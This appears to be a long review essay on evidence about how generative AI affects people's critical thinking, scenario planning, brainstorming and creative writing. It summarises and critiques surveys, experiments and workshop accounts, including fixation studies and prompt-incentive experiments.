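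People were less likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task. Each additional point of confidence, on a five-point scale, roughly halved the odds, which would lower a 59% chance of reporting critical thinking to about 42%. Each additional point of confidence in their own ability to do the task raised the odds by about 30%. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for confidence about the particular task.

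This fits the idea that people stop checking when they think an error is unlikely. But Lee and colleagues did not ask what the confidence was based on. It could come from polished answers or from a long record of good ones. The causation could also run the other way, since people who check often will find mistakes and may lose confidence.

In their survey, Lee and colleagues found no detectable difference in critical thinking between creating something, looking for information and asking for advice. This is weak evidence against the idea that artifact conversations in the Index differ only because of their tasks. The categories are broad, though, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real difference.

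The survey more strongly supports the idea that people check output outside the chat. When describing how they thought critically, 114 of the 319 participants mentioned comparing the output with other sources or with their own knowledge. A nurse who had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients checked it against her hospital's guidelines. A transcript of her conversation might show a finished pamphlet and no questions about it. Eleven participants said checking was not their job. One of them wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT and left the checking to another part of the team.

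When participants explained why they had not thought critically, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial and 44 said they lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota reported using AI to save time and having little left to ponder the result. Among those who wanted to do more but couldn't, 58 had trouble inspecting the answers, often because they did not know the subject, and 72 had trouble getting the AI to improve them. This last group had sometimes questioned the output but failed to revise it, the reverse of the pattern in the Index.

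The 59% figure includes more than questioning. Participants counted many activities as critical thinking, including rewriting prompts and changing the tone of an email to sound more like themselves. Some of these activities change the output without testing its content. Lee and colleagues also gave everyone examples of critical thinking at the start, which helped people recognise it but may have encouraged them to report more of it.

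Self-reports best capture the reasons people are aware of, such as a deadline or a task that seemed unimportant. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of a finished look, which could influence people without their noticing. Lee and colleagues found that participants sometimes confused using less effort overall with putting less effort into critical thinking, often when they were satisfied with the AI's answer. If a polished answer leaves people satisfied, their reports may be least reliable when the answer looks finished.

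## What happens in scenario planning with language models?

The water team started reading only after letting a model choose the two uncertainties and write the four futures. Planners who choose the uncertainties before a model writes anything are less likely to make that mistake, and at least three organisations have worked in this order. The little evidence on whether this order keeps people thinking comes from two experiments, a study of brainstorming sessions and two accounts of workshops. None of the five compared a polished scenario with a rough one, so any link between their results and how finished a scenario looks is an inference.

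### Moderate and heavy use

In *Generative artificial intelligence for managerial foresight*, Cristofaro, Augier and Leoni (2026) gave 252 professionals 90 minutes to think of ways to extend a new vacuum cleaner from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, such as adding features or selling it to different customers. Three of the four groups first did a foresight exercise in which they imagined the next ten years of the start-up that made the vacuum cleaner, including its resources and changes in technology and politics. One of these groups did the exercise without AI, another had to send ChatGPT between 5 and 15 prompts during it, and the third had to send at least 16. Participants were not supposed to use ChatGPT for the product ideas.

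Three experts scored the ideas from 3 to 9 for business potential, originality in the market and feasibility. People who skipped the exercise averaged 5.10, and those who did it without AI averaged 6.25. Those who used ChatGPT moderately averaged 7.20, but those who used it heavily averaged 5.35. Scores rose and then fell as AI use increased, a pattern researchers call an inverted U.

Cristofaro and colleagues think imagining the future improves people's ideas by making them put in more mental effort. They call this effort cognitive engagement and measured it as minutes spent on the task. In their statistical model, the exercise raised engagement (a coefficient of 1.25) and engagement raised the idea scores (0.65). Multiplying the two gives 0.81, the exercise's effect on idea scores through engagement. They present this as the figure for moderate AI use and give −0.45 for heavy use and −0.35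 for no use.

These coefficients are hard to interpret. The results table lists −0.45 and −0.35 differently, as the terms that allow a relationship to curve. It also labels the coefficients as unstandardised, which would make each extra minute worth 0.65 points before allowing for the curve. At that rate, the moderate users, who spent 27 minutes longer on the task than people without AI, would have scored more than 17 points higher on a scale only six points wide.

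The group averages are easier to interpret, and they are a bigger problem for the explanation. Moderate users spent an average of 61 minutes on the task, heavy users 45 and people without AI 34. If more time meant more engagement, and more engagement meant better ideas, heavy users should have scored higher than people without AI. Instead they scored 0.9 points lower. Time on task could explain why moderate users scored higher than people without AI, but not why heavy users scored lower. Some of the AI users' time also went on typing prompts and waiting for replies, which may not involve much thought.

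The heavy users may have been rushing. Even if both groups had spent all their time prompting, the heavy users would have averaged less than three minutes per prompt, while the moderate users would have had at least four. The heavy users also had a quota of 16 prompts to meet, so they may not have read the answers closely. The result may not apply to a planner who sends twenty prompts because each answer gives her something new to ask.

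Fifteen prompts is not a safe limit either. Cristofaro and colleagues chose that number after a pilot with 18 people, mostly doctoral students, by looking at plots for where the pattern seemed to change.

The researchers also can't show that moderate use strengthens the effect of the exercise, because they didn't compare people who did and didn't do the exercise at each level of AI use. That would have taken six groups, and they ran four. Some of the moderate users' advantage might have come simply from discussing the company with ChatGPT, whether or not they had to imagine its future.

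Heavy AI users' responses afterwards suggest that they had too much to think about. Of these responses, 44% described feeling overwhelmed, and 36% described trouble fitting the information together. The paper's summary instead attributes cognitive offloading and fixation (staying close to the first idea) to heavy use. But offloading would have left these users with less to think about, and fixation came up among people without AI, where 40% of responses described being stuck on early ideas. The heavy users' experience is closer to Kim and Mei's account of overload, although the material reached them over many exchanges and not as one complete draft.

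The task also covered only a small part of scenario planning. People imagined one company's future and then proposed products for it. They didn't have to choose which uncertainties mattered most or build several contrasting futures.

### Longer lists and less ownership

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, published in *Strategy Science*, reports an experiment in which 348 people who had been responsible for business strategy at work watched pitch videos from two start-ups. The start-up selling a water-filter bottle went on to succeed, while the one selling a charging device failed. Participants listed the pros and cons of each from an investor's point of view, then chose the one they expected to do better. Some had a chatbot to help with the lists, and some had only three minutes per start-up, including watching the video.

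The researchers treated the lists as a record of people's mental representations, the simplified pictures people use to think about a problem. For each start-up, they counted how many of ten possible strategic categories each person covered, such as costs, market size and funding. They also calculated how many points the person made in each category.

| | No time limit, no chatbot | No time limit, chatbot | Time limit, no chatbot | Time limit, chatbot |
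|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories covered (out of 20) | 4.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Points per category | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Chose the start-up that succeeded | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |

With unlimited time, people with the chatbot covered more than twice as many categories as people without it. They also looked further beyond the customer, with 42% of their points about matters like costs, competitors and funding, compared with 17% for the other group. The water team could have benefited from this kind of help.

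But the lists may reflect the chatbot more than the people using it. The researchers had instructed it to give pros and cons in the same categories that they later counted, so someone who copied its answer would appear to have a broad view of the start-up without having thought about it. Lists made with the chatbot also differed more from the average list. That could be a sign of independent thinking or just a result of their length, since long lists tend to differ more from the average.

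A memory test suggests that people may not have taken everything in. Under the time limit, people without the chatbot recalled an average of 1.99 of their own points, apparently out of two. People with it recalled 1.44 of their own and 1.20 of the chatbot's.

The chatbot also lowered people's sense that the list was theirs, by about half a standard deviation both with and without a time limit. Chatbot users reported more information overload, and they felt more rushed even without a time limit. A planner may drop a bad scenario more readily if she didn't write it, but she may also care less about working out why it is bad. The experiment didn't measure either effect, so it isn't clear how a weaker sense of ownership affects questioning.

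Neither the chatbot nor the time limit made a detectable difference to how often people chose the right start-up, but the estimates are imprecise. Under the time limit, people with the chatbot were right 10.5 percentage points more often than people without it, and the data are compatible with anything from about 4 points less often to 25 points more. Everyone judged the same two start-ups, so a different pair might have given a different result. The researchers told the chatbot to use only information from the videos, which ruled out much of what a planner might want from a model.

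Choosing a winner is also a forecast, which is not what scenario planning is for. A broad list could help a planning team find an uncertainty it had missed, even if it doesn't help anyone predict which start-up will succeed. The team will find that uncertainty only if someone reads the list and thinks about it.

### Asking a model what might happen next

The Futures Wheel is a brainstorming method that comes closer to scenario work. People start with a change, list what would follow from it, and then list what would follow from those consequences. For example, someone who starts with a talking toy that answers children's science questions might write that children stop asking their parents, then that parents lose track of what their children believe, and then a consequence for schools or public health.

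Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, used the method to look for the risks of four uses of AI: the talking toy, a companion chatbot, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that matches people who want to end their lives with providers of assisted dying. They focused on systemic risks, which could spread widely through society, because people find these hard to foresee.

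Forty-two experts in relevant fields, such as teachers and psychologists, and 42 laypeople each worked through a wheel alone on a computer. Forty-eight of them had no AI. The other 36 could ask for help in a chat window or press a button to generate consequences. Unlike the water team, they started with an empty wheel and could decide which steps, if any, to hand over to the AI. Fröhling and colleagues then pooled the wheels from the six people in each group and removed duplicates.

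Experts without AI came up with 7 to 17 distinct risks for each use, while experts who could ask AI for help came up with 23 to 32. Laypeople found 14 to 20 without AI and 13 to 23 with it, so access to AI seems to have made little difference to them.

The paper reports on the finished lists but not on how often people asked for help, so the experts' gain is hard to interpret. The experts may have used a suggestion or two to get past a block and then continued on their own, or they may have pressed the button repeatedly and kept whatever appeared. Both would produce a longer list, but the second takes very little thought. A record of the button presses and any changes people made to the suggestions would help distinguish the two.

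It is also unclear whether the help led people to think on a larger scale. Other experts, who didn't know where each risk came from, judged which risks were systemic. Without AI, 12% to 43% of a group's risks were usually judged systemic, although in one group they all were. The results section gives a range of 43% to 63% with AI, but the introduction gives a low of 24%. If 24% is right, the longer lists may have contained much the same mix of risks as before.

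Fröhling and colleagues also ran the wheel without human participants. Six simulated participants, each a language model with an assigned attitude such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic", filled in three rounds of consequences. Experts judged 93% of the resulting risks to be systemic.

These simulated participants had instructions to state each consequence as a present certainty, so the list has entries such as "Trust in mental health systems collapses nationally", which is a guess worded as fact. Fröhling and colleagues warn that people may mistake polished output for a validated assessment. They didn't test whether tentative wording would make people question the same risks more.

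Seven senior specialists did question the list, in interviews where they ranked 85 of these risks and looked for gaps. They described the coverage as broad but added 19 risks of their own. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse and the school and the police never heard about it. The two who reviewed the toy also raised the electronic waste it would create. None of the models' risks were environmental. The specialists also rejected some risks. One set aside data breaches because they could happen with any AI system, and another doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion.

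So people can question a model's complete list, at least when an interviewer asks them to rank the items and say what is missing. Nobody asked the water team to do either. The specialists also knew their fields well, and even they disagreed about which risks were systemic. For the assisted-dying app, one judged 58% of the risks systemic and another 92%. A planner reviewing scenarios for 2045 can't expect a colleague to settle whether she has found a real weakness.

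Several specialists said that starting from a list, rather than from scratch, let them concentrate on filtering and setting priorities, which may be a good use of their time. But no specialists started without the list, so we can't know whether it also steered them away from risks they would otherwise have thought of. Fröhling and colleagues suggest trying the reverse, with experts supplying the early ideas and the models elaborating on them.

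### Workshops where people choose the assumptions first

A workshop in the Swedish city of Borås used roughly that order. *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes how ten managers from a municipal energy and environmental company planned for the future of recycling. They worked from a table of seven themes, including sorting, energy prices and who handles the waste, and each theme had two or three possible directions. The trends in the table came from an earlier workshop with the same managers.

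The managers split into two groups, and each group chose one direction for every theme. A facilitator turned the choices into a prompt for ChatGPT, which drafted the scenarios while the managers attended a presentation. The groups then discussed what each draft would mean for the company, using questions about which skills and resources the company would need more or less of. Both drafts still counted as unfinished, and the facilitators revised them with the managers.

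The managers therefore made the choice that the water team had left to its model. They also had 288 possible combinations to choose from, based on seven themes with two or three directions each, compared with four in the water team's grid.

Even so, the two groups chose the same direction on four of the seven themes. In both futures, products use complex materials, reuse has increased, digital tracking covers most products and recycling is as thorough as possible. The titles, "EU's most sustainable circular city" and "Tough match", make the scenarios sound more different than they are. Persson and colleagues noticed the similarity and attributed it to the overlap in the prompts. They had also given the groups two ready-made scenarios, which covered the directions that neither group chose on those four themes. Without these, a reader might not have realised how much the two new stories had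 in common.

In one scenario, ChatGPT also made a judgement that nobody had asked for, presenting at least one trend as good when some of the managers thought it was bad, and this started a discussion. The clarifying-question experiment gives some reason to expect the managers not to question the judgement, because participants in that experiment missed more errors in the parts of an answer that the assistant had asked them about. The managers may have done better because they read the drafts as a group and had questions to work through. It may also be easier to notice that a text disagrees with you than to notice that a pair of earbuds blocks out traffic.

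Six of the ten managers answered a survey in the following weeks. On average they leaned towards agreeing that creating a scenario had given them a sense of ownership (3.8 out of 5) and agreed more strongly that ChatGPT had added value (4.3). This looks more encouraging than the start-up experiment, where the chatbot weakened people's sense of ownership. One possible reason is that the managers chose the ingredients themselves, while the chatbot in the experiment supplied the points. But Borås had no comparison group working without ChatGPT, six replies are too few to rely on, and one of the six managers remembered almost nothing about the scenarios.

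Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe a University of Oxford method in *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, in which people do even more before a model drafts the story. They begin with the "ghost scenario", the future that a company's current strategy takes for granted. Planners identify the assumptions in it and build futures that contradict them.

At Fazer, a Finnish food company, planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions the business held. Twenty senior staff from different departments then spent two days working on eight of them. One of the resulting scenarios described a world in which measures against climate change fail and the crops that Fazer depends on suffer. Until then, the company had mainly thought of climate change as a reason to cut its emissions, and questioning the assumptions behind its strategy changed that outlook.

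Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, brought its own staff together with outsiders, including an executive who had recently worked for a close competitor. Groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI would create skilled jobs or displace workers on a large scale. They then mapped a chain of events that could plausibly lead to a given set of outcomes by 2040. A language model turned the maps into stories about life in Britain only after the groups had finished them. The strategy team also made the stories into three-minute videos.

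| | Before the model wrote the scenarios | What the model wrote | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water team (invented example) | The team asked for four scenarios | The uncertainties, the futures and the summary | One planner corrected two place names |
| Borås | Managers chose a direction for each of seven themes | First drafts of two scenarios | Managers discussed the drafts and helped revise them |
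| Fazer | Staff challenged assumptions behind the strategy and sketched futures | Fuller versions of sketches of 200 to 300 words | Outside experts reviewed the descriptions |
| Unum | Staff and outsiders mapped events from opposing claims | Stories about life in 2040 | Executives watched videos of the stories and discussed what they meant for the strategy |

In the three real cases, people argued about the assumptions before they saw a finished text. If they then stopped thinking because the story read well, they would have lost less than the water team did. That is a good reason to work in this order, but it doesn't show that the order keeps people engaged. Ramirez and colleagues did not measure engagement or try a different order, and two of the four work for the companies they describe. They estimate that using AI cut the time needed to produce the stories and videos by 50% at Fazer and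 40% at Unum. Writing and production are probably the safest steps to speed up.

Before the workshop, Unum's team also used models to find sources on 15 topics. The team then read the sources itself to judge whether they were credible, but this check would not reveal sources the models had missed. Such gaps could narrow the discussion before anyone had seen a draft.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend treating prompting as a continuing exchange, and two of Fazer's prompts show how much the results depend on what people ask for. In one, Fazer asked the model to make a description of the future "more captivating" in light of certain insights, which mostly changes how the scenario reads. In another, Fazer asked for a second opinion, including reasons why the future might not be plausible, which can expose a weakness in the scenario. A team short of time could easily send the first prompt and skip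 the second.

Doing the thinking first helps the people who do it, but Unum's executives saw the finished scenarios mainly through the videos. They had earlier answered questions about future trends, but according to the account, it was the workshop groups who mapped the events. Ramirez and colleagues report that the videos led to useful discussion and quickly gave the executives a shared understanding of each future. That is helpful if the next step is to test a strategy against each scenario, though it could also mean that nobody asked whether one event would really lead to the next. Unum could have checked by giving some executives the workshop's maps and others the videos, then comparing the questions they raised.

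## What happens in brainstorming and creative drafting?

People who have seen one solution to a problem tend to think of similar ones. Design researchers call this fixation, and they studied it long before people used chatbots for ideas. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked student designers to come up with products such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that wouldn't spill. Some students were also shown a picture of an existing solution. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but those who had seen the picture made designs more like it, sometimes copying features that did not suit the task.

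*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) explains that seeing an example makes its surface features easy to recall, so they dominate what a designer thinks of next. A complete AI draft could have the same effect. A planner who reads four future scenarios based on a drying climate and population growth might work hard for another week, but only on improving those four rather than looking for others. The draft's polish may matter little, since a rough idea can be just as easy to recall.

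Fixation affects professionals as well as beginners, according to several studies cited in *How Visualization Designers Perceive and Use Inspiration* (2025). It isn't always harmful. The design researcher Nigel Cross has pointed out that expert designers often behave much as fixated designers do.

Whether fixation matters depends on whether the outcome of interest is the quality of each person's result, the variety of results across people, or how deeply each person thought. In online design contests, average quality is higher but designs are less original when entrants can see the leading entries than when entries stay hidden. An example can therefore help each designer while making the designs more alike, but neither result shows how much thinking anyone did.

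### Sketching with an image generator

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, tested fixation with Midjourney V4, the image generator's default version in May 2023. Sixty people with some visual design experience had 20 minutes to sketch as many characters as they could for a kind, intelligent chatbot. All saw the same example, a cute robot with 14 features that the researchers tracked. Twenty had no help, 20 could search Google Images and 20 could use Midjourney.

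Two raters counted how many of the robot's features each sketch repeated. The researchers' estimates work out to about 3.3 features in a typical sketch without help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. People with Midjourney clearly copied more than people without help, but the gap between Midjourney and image search is too small to attribute to AI. Looking at more pictures may have been enough to increase copying.

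According to the paper's summary, people with AI also produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas, but the evidence for this is weaker. They drew 92 of the 277 sketches, about a third. They probably drew fewer than people without help, but this gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for time spent away from sketching. Originality, measured by how few other participants had the same kind of idea, fell by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers call negligible.

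The prompts suggest how people ended up copying the example. Of 117 prompts, 44% reused a word from the instructions and 57% contained "robot", "chatbot" or a similar word. Of the images Midjourney returned, 44% showed humanoid robots much like the example. The more of the example's features Midjourney's images had, the more the next sketch tended to have (a correlation of 0.56). Some people had probably already settled on a robot and would have drawn one whatever Midjourney showed them.

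Other participants avoided copying the example robot but became fixated on Midjourney's images instead, which Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call fixation displacement. One person typed "goddess" and drew three similar women's faces that closely followed the pictures on screen. These sketches scored low on fixation because the score counted only the robot's features. Fixation displacement is closer to what might happen to a planner using a chatbot, but the researchers describe it through examples and don't say how common it was. Another participant started with "dragon", moved on to a robot version of Einstein, and finally drew an abstract design unlike the example.

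Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suspect that Midjourney's highly finished images made people conform to them more. They cite earlier work in which abstract or partly completed examples led to more varied ideas, but they did not compare finished images with rough ones. Partial examples also give people less to copy, so the greater variety may not come from their unfinished look. The rough suggestions in *Ai.llude* were hard to interpret for the same reason.

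### Editing a finished poem

People who are given a finished poem have even less to decide. *Establishing the importance of co-creation and self-efficacy in creative collaboration* (McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, 48 people wrote an eight-line poem on their own. Another 48 received a complete poem from an AI system, which they could leave alone, edit or delete. They could also replace any line with one from a list of alternatives. Ten published poets, who did not know how the poems had been written, rated each poem's creativity from 1 to 40.

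Poems that people wrote alone averaged 18.2, system drafts that people edited averaged 12.6, and unedited system drafts averaged 9.5. Editing therefore closed only about a third of the gap between the system's poems and the ones people wrote alone. Many of the people who edited would probably have done better to delete the draft and start again.

The second experiment, with 152 people, added a group of co-creators. They chose the poem's theme, wrote the first line and then took turns with the system. They could edit anything at any stage. Their poems averaged 14.7, compared with 12.5 for editors and 15.7 for people writing alone.

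McGuire and colleagues conclude that people must be co-creators to benefit from generative AI in creative work. But the co-creators scored one point lower on average than people without AI, and the data are compatible with anything from about a point better to three points worse. The experiment shows only that co-creation did less damage than editing.

The study also doesn't show why co-creators' poems were rated higher than editors'. Co-creators chose their theme, while editors received a random one, and co-creators wrote half the lines themselves. Either difference could have helped, as could starting without a complete draft. McGuire and colleagues emphasise creative self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do creative work well. Co-creators rated theirs at 4.6 out of 7 and editors at 3.7, and in the researchers' model this accounts for about a third of the difference in the poets'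 ratings. But participants rated their self-efficacy after writing, so some may have felt more capable because their poem had turned out well.

The AI was an older poetry generator trained on ordinary web text, not a chatbot. Because its poems were poor, the experiments don't show how much of the harm came from starting with a finished draft and how much came from starting with a bad one. Starting with a much better poem might not lower the quality of the final version, and could even raise it.

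The order of work may not be the whole explanation either. *Sequential Human-AI Collaboration Impairs Narrative Creativity in University Students* reports a randomised trial in which 112 students wrote stories in two stages. Stories written with AI were less creative than those written alone, whether the AI went first or second. Fixation on an AI draft could explain the result when the AI went first, but it can't easily explain the result when the AI went second, because the student had already begun the story.

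### Who develops the idea

With a newer model, people can get the best ideas by accepting the AI's version unchanged. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to think of a new use for a car's existing features, such as its cameras or sensors. In the model-led version, a person proposed an idea of up to ten words, GPT-4.1 rewrote it once to make it more original and useful, and the person could then change the result. In two human-led versions, the person also proposed the first idea but developed more of it themselves. In one of these, the model offered suggestions, and in the other it supplied facts and analogies and then asked questions. Other participants had an ordinary chatbot or no AI.

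The experiment therefore varied who developed the idea, not who proposed it. Four specialists from a car maker's innovation department rated the results. To measure variety, the researchers converted each idea into numbers that represent its meaning and calculated how far it was from the average of the others in its group.

| | Idea quality | Variety across people | Feeling of ownership (out of 7) | Mental workload (out of 100) |
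|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.1 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 2.70 | 0.378 | 5.0 | 50 |
| Model rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.0 | 41 |
| Model offers suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.2 | 58 |
| Model asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.7 | 60 |

When the model rewrote people's ideas, the results were the highest in quality and took the least effort, but they were also the least varied, and people felt little ownership of them. When the model asked questions instead, people's ideas were still better than those produced without AI, and more varied than the rewritten ones. People who answered questions felt more ownership than those whose ideas were rewritten, but less than those who worked without AI.

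To see how far people had developed their ideas, the researchers read 20 conversations from each of the four groups that used AI. In the model-led group, 18 of the 20 people accepted the rewrite without adding anything substantive. The rewrites scored well, so this was a reasonable choice for anyone who only wanted a good idea. In the suggestion group, five people added nothing and 11 added only minor details, mostly ones the model had already proposed.

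Everyone in the question group developed their idea substantially, and 40% added something new. One person first proposed using a car's cameras for video calls, then turned the idea into a system for spotting threats after the model mentioned that the cameras could see in low light. But some of the difference follows from the design, because people have to write something to answer a question and can accept a rewrite without writing anything. The questions got people to do more work, but the result doesn't show that they became more willing to think without prompting.

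In the coded conversations, people who developed their ideas further tended to end up with more distinctive ones (a correlation of 0.28), but Maier and colleagues found no detectable link with quality. A manager who sees only one good proposal therefore can't tell how much thought its author put into it. She may notice the effect of less thinking only when she compares a whole team's proposals and finds them similar.

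In a second experiment, 640 people were asked for ideas for a product that students would buy for less than £40. Rewriting and questions again each produced better ideas than no AI, by about half a standard deviation. Ideas were again less varied with rewriting than with questions, but this time they were more varied with suggestions than with questions. So whether questions or suggestions lead to more varied ideas may depend on the task, and designers should not assume that suggestions always narrow people's ideas.

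### Paying people to be original

Some of the sameness in AI-assisted writing may come from writers' goals, if those goals affect how much of a draft they keep. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested this by offering different rewards. In one study, 200 people wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 mini however they liked but had to send it at least one prompt.

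Some writers expected a bonus only if their work was among the most original. The rest expected one if they met a standard for technical quality, such as clear organisation, and the researchers told them that originality would not count. Jo and Raghavan acknowledge that only the first group was competing for the bonus, so competition may explain part of the effect.

Among people with AI, 91% of story writers and 83% of pitch writers asked it for at least one complete draft. The researchers measured how much of the final text came from the model by looking for matching sequences of words, excluding any the person had typed in the prompt. In the pitches, the median share of AI text was 87% among people rewarded for quality and 67% among people rewarded for originality. Three-word matches counted, so some phrases about the camera could have matched by chance, but the pattern was similar when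 the researchers required ten words.

AI-assisted pitches also differed more from each other when the reward was for originality, on six of seven measures based on meaning or style. The stories mostly showed the same tendency, but it was not statistically significant.

The model's first pitches were far more alike than pitches people wrote without AI. By one measure, the final pitches kept 68% of this extra similarity when people were rewarded for quality and 19% when they were rewarded for originality. The first pitches were about equally alike under both rewards on that measure, so most of the difference came from what people did afterwards.

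People rewarded for originality wrote pitches of modestly lower technical quality, as judged by a language model. But their pitches were more varied than other people's even when the quality scores were the same, so lower quality alone does not explain the variety. Even with this reward, AI-assisted writing was still somewhat more alike than unaided writing on most measures.

After the task, participants often described AI as a tool and themselves as in charge. Even people who had kept most of the model's words and made only small edits spoke of making a text "more like my voice" or adapting it to their taste. Jo and Raghavan suggest that participants felt in control because they could use the AI however they liked. Many had also disliked the first draft and asked for another, which is an obvious way to exercise control. People can easily remember the words they changed but may not notice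 the choices they took over from the draft.

Story writers had a better reason than pitch writers to feel in control, because they spent up to five minutes outlining a main character, a setting, a conflict and an ending before they could use the AI. A writer could keep most of the model's wording and still have invented the plot, much as the managers in Borås chose the elements of scenarios that ChatGPT then drafted. The pitch writers had no separate planning stage, so the model may have determined more of the content of their texts.

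### Does iteration escape the first draft?

In *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy*, Saharan, Saharan and colleagues (2026) present a dispute between two invented characters. The Enthusiast says that a serious designer rejects the first output, revises it and prompts again. The Skeptic replies that even many rounds of this aren't the same as making something without AI, because the designer is always responding to something already formed. Saharan and colleagues think both have a point.

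The Enthusiast is right that judging AI by its first draft is misleading. In Jo and Raghavan's study, stories grew more varied as writers worked on them, and when people asked for several drafts, the later ones were closer to human writing. In an iterative, model-led version of Maier and colleagues' second experiment, people chose among the model's suggestions in two stages, and the results were about a quarter of a standard deviation more varied than those from a single rewrite.

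Correlational evidence suggests that rejecting a draft and writing something else does more for variety than refining the draft through further prompts. Story writers who kept a lot of AI text more often asked the model for partial edits. Those who kept little were more likely to ask for a full draft, then made few further requests and did more of the writing themselves. People rewarded for originality spent up to 50% more time composing prompts for their stories, without a matching gain in variety.

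Experience with AI didn't seem to lead people to work this way. People who kept more of the model's text reported more experience writing with AI, although they may have had another goal, such as saving effort.

Iteration can also make people feel less responsible for the result. In Maier and colleagues' second experiment, people who chose among the model's suggestions in two stages felt less ownership than those who received a single rewrite. The difference was roughly 0.8 standard deviations, even though choosing kept them involved for longer.

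The Skeptic can cite the edited poems and the three similar faces, where people stayed close to something already formed. But seeing a complete draft evidently doesn't have this effect on everyone. Most of the story writers who kept little AI text had asked for a complete draft, yet their stories were generally as varied as those of people who wrote alone. These writers may have had their own strong ideas from the start. Because the researchers did not assign people to keep more or less of the draft, the comparison can't show whether rejecting it would work as well for others.

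The two characters also disagree about whether prompting is a form of thinking. The Enthusiast says it forces people to work out what they want. The Skeptic answers that designers think by sketching, while a prompt puts the idea into words, outside the medium of the work. This objection is weaker for a planner, whose scenarios are also written in words. But the Enthusiast's claim depends on what people type. In the Midjourney experiment, the average prompt was 3.5 words long, and one participant's first prompt, "kind loving caring robot", added little to the instructions they had just read.

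Saharan and colleagues are most concerned about judgement, which they think people develop through the many small decisions involved in making something. If they are right, a writer could produce an excellent and distinctive story by iterating with AI and still miss some of what she would have learned by drafting it herself. These experiments can't settle that part of the dispute because none of them tested whether people could explain their choices afterwards or do better work later without AI.

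## Does it help if output comes in stages or says what is unfinished?

If a complete draft narrows what people think of next, a tool could deliver an outline first, or deliver the whole draft with the doubtful parts marked. The evidence for working in stages is encouraging, but most of it is about what people produce rather than whether they question the AI's output. The evidence on marking doubtful parts is mixed, and one kind of marking made people check less.

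### Outline first, prose later

Kim and Mei make three proposals, all meant to spare a writer from judging everything at once. A tool could give her an outline to revise before it writes any prose. It could ask about her goals and what she already understands before it generates anything. It could also match each response to the level of her request, so that it answers a question about structure with comments on structure rather than a rewritten essay.

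The proposals rest on a distinction between work that teaches a writer little, such as fixing typos or formatting citations, and work that teaches her a lot, such as working out an argument or noticing that two of her claims conflict. She can safely hand over the first kind, but a request such as "write an essay arguing that..." hands over both. The water team did this when it asked for four scenarios, because the model chose the uncertainties as well as typing the text.

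Under these proposals, the team would begin its session by answering the tool's questions, which might cover what decision the scenarios are for, what the team expects to happen by 2045, and what could prove that expectation wrong. Suppose the city has to decide next year whether to build a desalination plant. Someone might point out that the plant makes sense only if customers will pay for it, and the team would then be considering willingness to pay before the model had suggested anything.

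Next, the tool would return a plain list of a dozen forces, with no titles or stories. The team would rank them by importance and uncertainty and pick two, which is the step it originally skipped. The tool would then draw the grid, and it would write the four futures only after the team had agreed on the grid. If a planner then asked whether population growth was the right second axis, the tool would discuss the axis and leave the stories alone. Otherwise she might get another 3,000-word report built on a new axis and have to judge it from the beginning.

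Whether stages help depends heavily on the details. If the tool delivered the grid first, the team would have less to read, but the model would still have made the most important choice. The team could also approve each of four stages as hastily as it would have approved the finished report. Some faults only show up in the full report. For example, two sensible axes can produce two futures that call for exactly the same investments, and nobody will notice until the stories are written. The team would therefore still need to read the full report against the grid.

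Research on people writing without AI gives some support to this order of work. *CoWriter* (2026), which describes a staged tool for writing documents with a model, cites studies that link better documents to detailed goal-setting, brainstorming and outlining before drafting. But a writer who makes her own outline does much more thinking than one who approves a model's.

### Exploring ideas before refining one

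Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs. Fixation*, tested HAICo, an image-making tool that separates finding ideas from refining one. Someone who wants a poster telling students to spend less time on their phones first gets a grid of cards, each with a title, a thumbnail and a short description of a concept from a remote field, such as mythology or internet culture. One card suggested the "interrupting cow" joke. The user can edit the cards, ask for more or write her own before turning one into a full image. She refines the image by typing what she wants to change and choosing from menus of ways to change it. She can return to the ideas at any point.

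Twenty-four people, most of them from computer science, made posters with HAICo and with ChatGPT, on a different theme each time. Half used HAICo first. Judges rated the HAICo posters as more novel (3.22 out of 5, compared with 2.41), and the posters each person kept were more varied (0.48 compared with 0.36 on a measure of how different the images were). The posters did not differ detectably in how well they promoted the intended behaviour. Four of the five judges had also taken part in the experiment, but they didn't know which tool had produced which poster.

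People explored more separate ideas with HAICo than with ChatGPT (an average of 2.9 compared with 2.0), even though they sent fewer refinement requests for each idea (1.6 compared with 2.9).

It is less clear that HAICo made people think harder. The tool instructed its model to look for connections in distant fields, and in a separate test this instruction produced more varied ideas than asking the model to be creative and diverse. A user could therefore have got an unusual poster by clicking on the cow, with very little thought. Wen and colleagues compared two whole tools, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from delaying the image and how much from better suggestions. They also didn't measure whether people questioned what they got.

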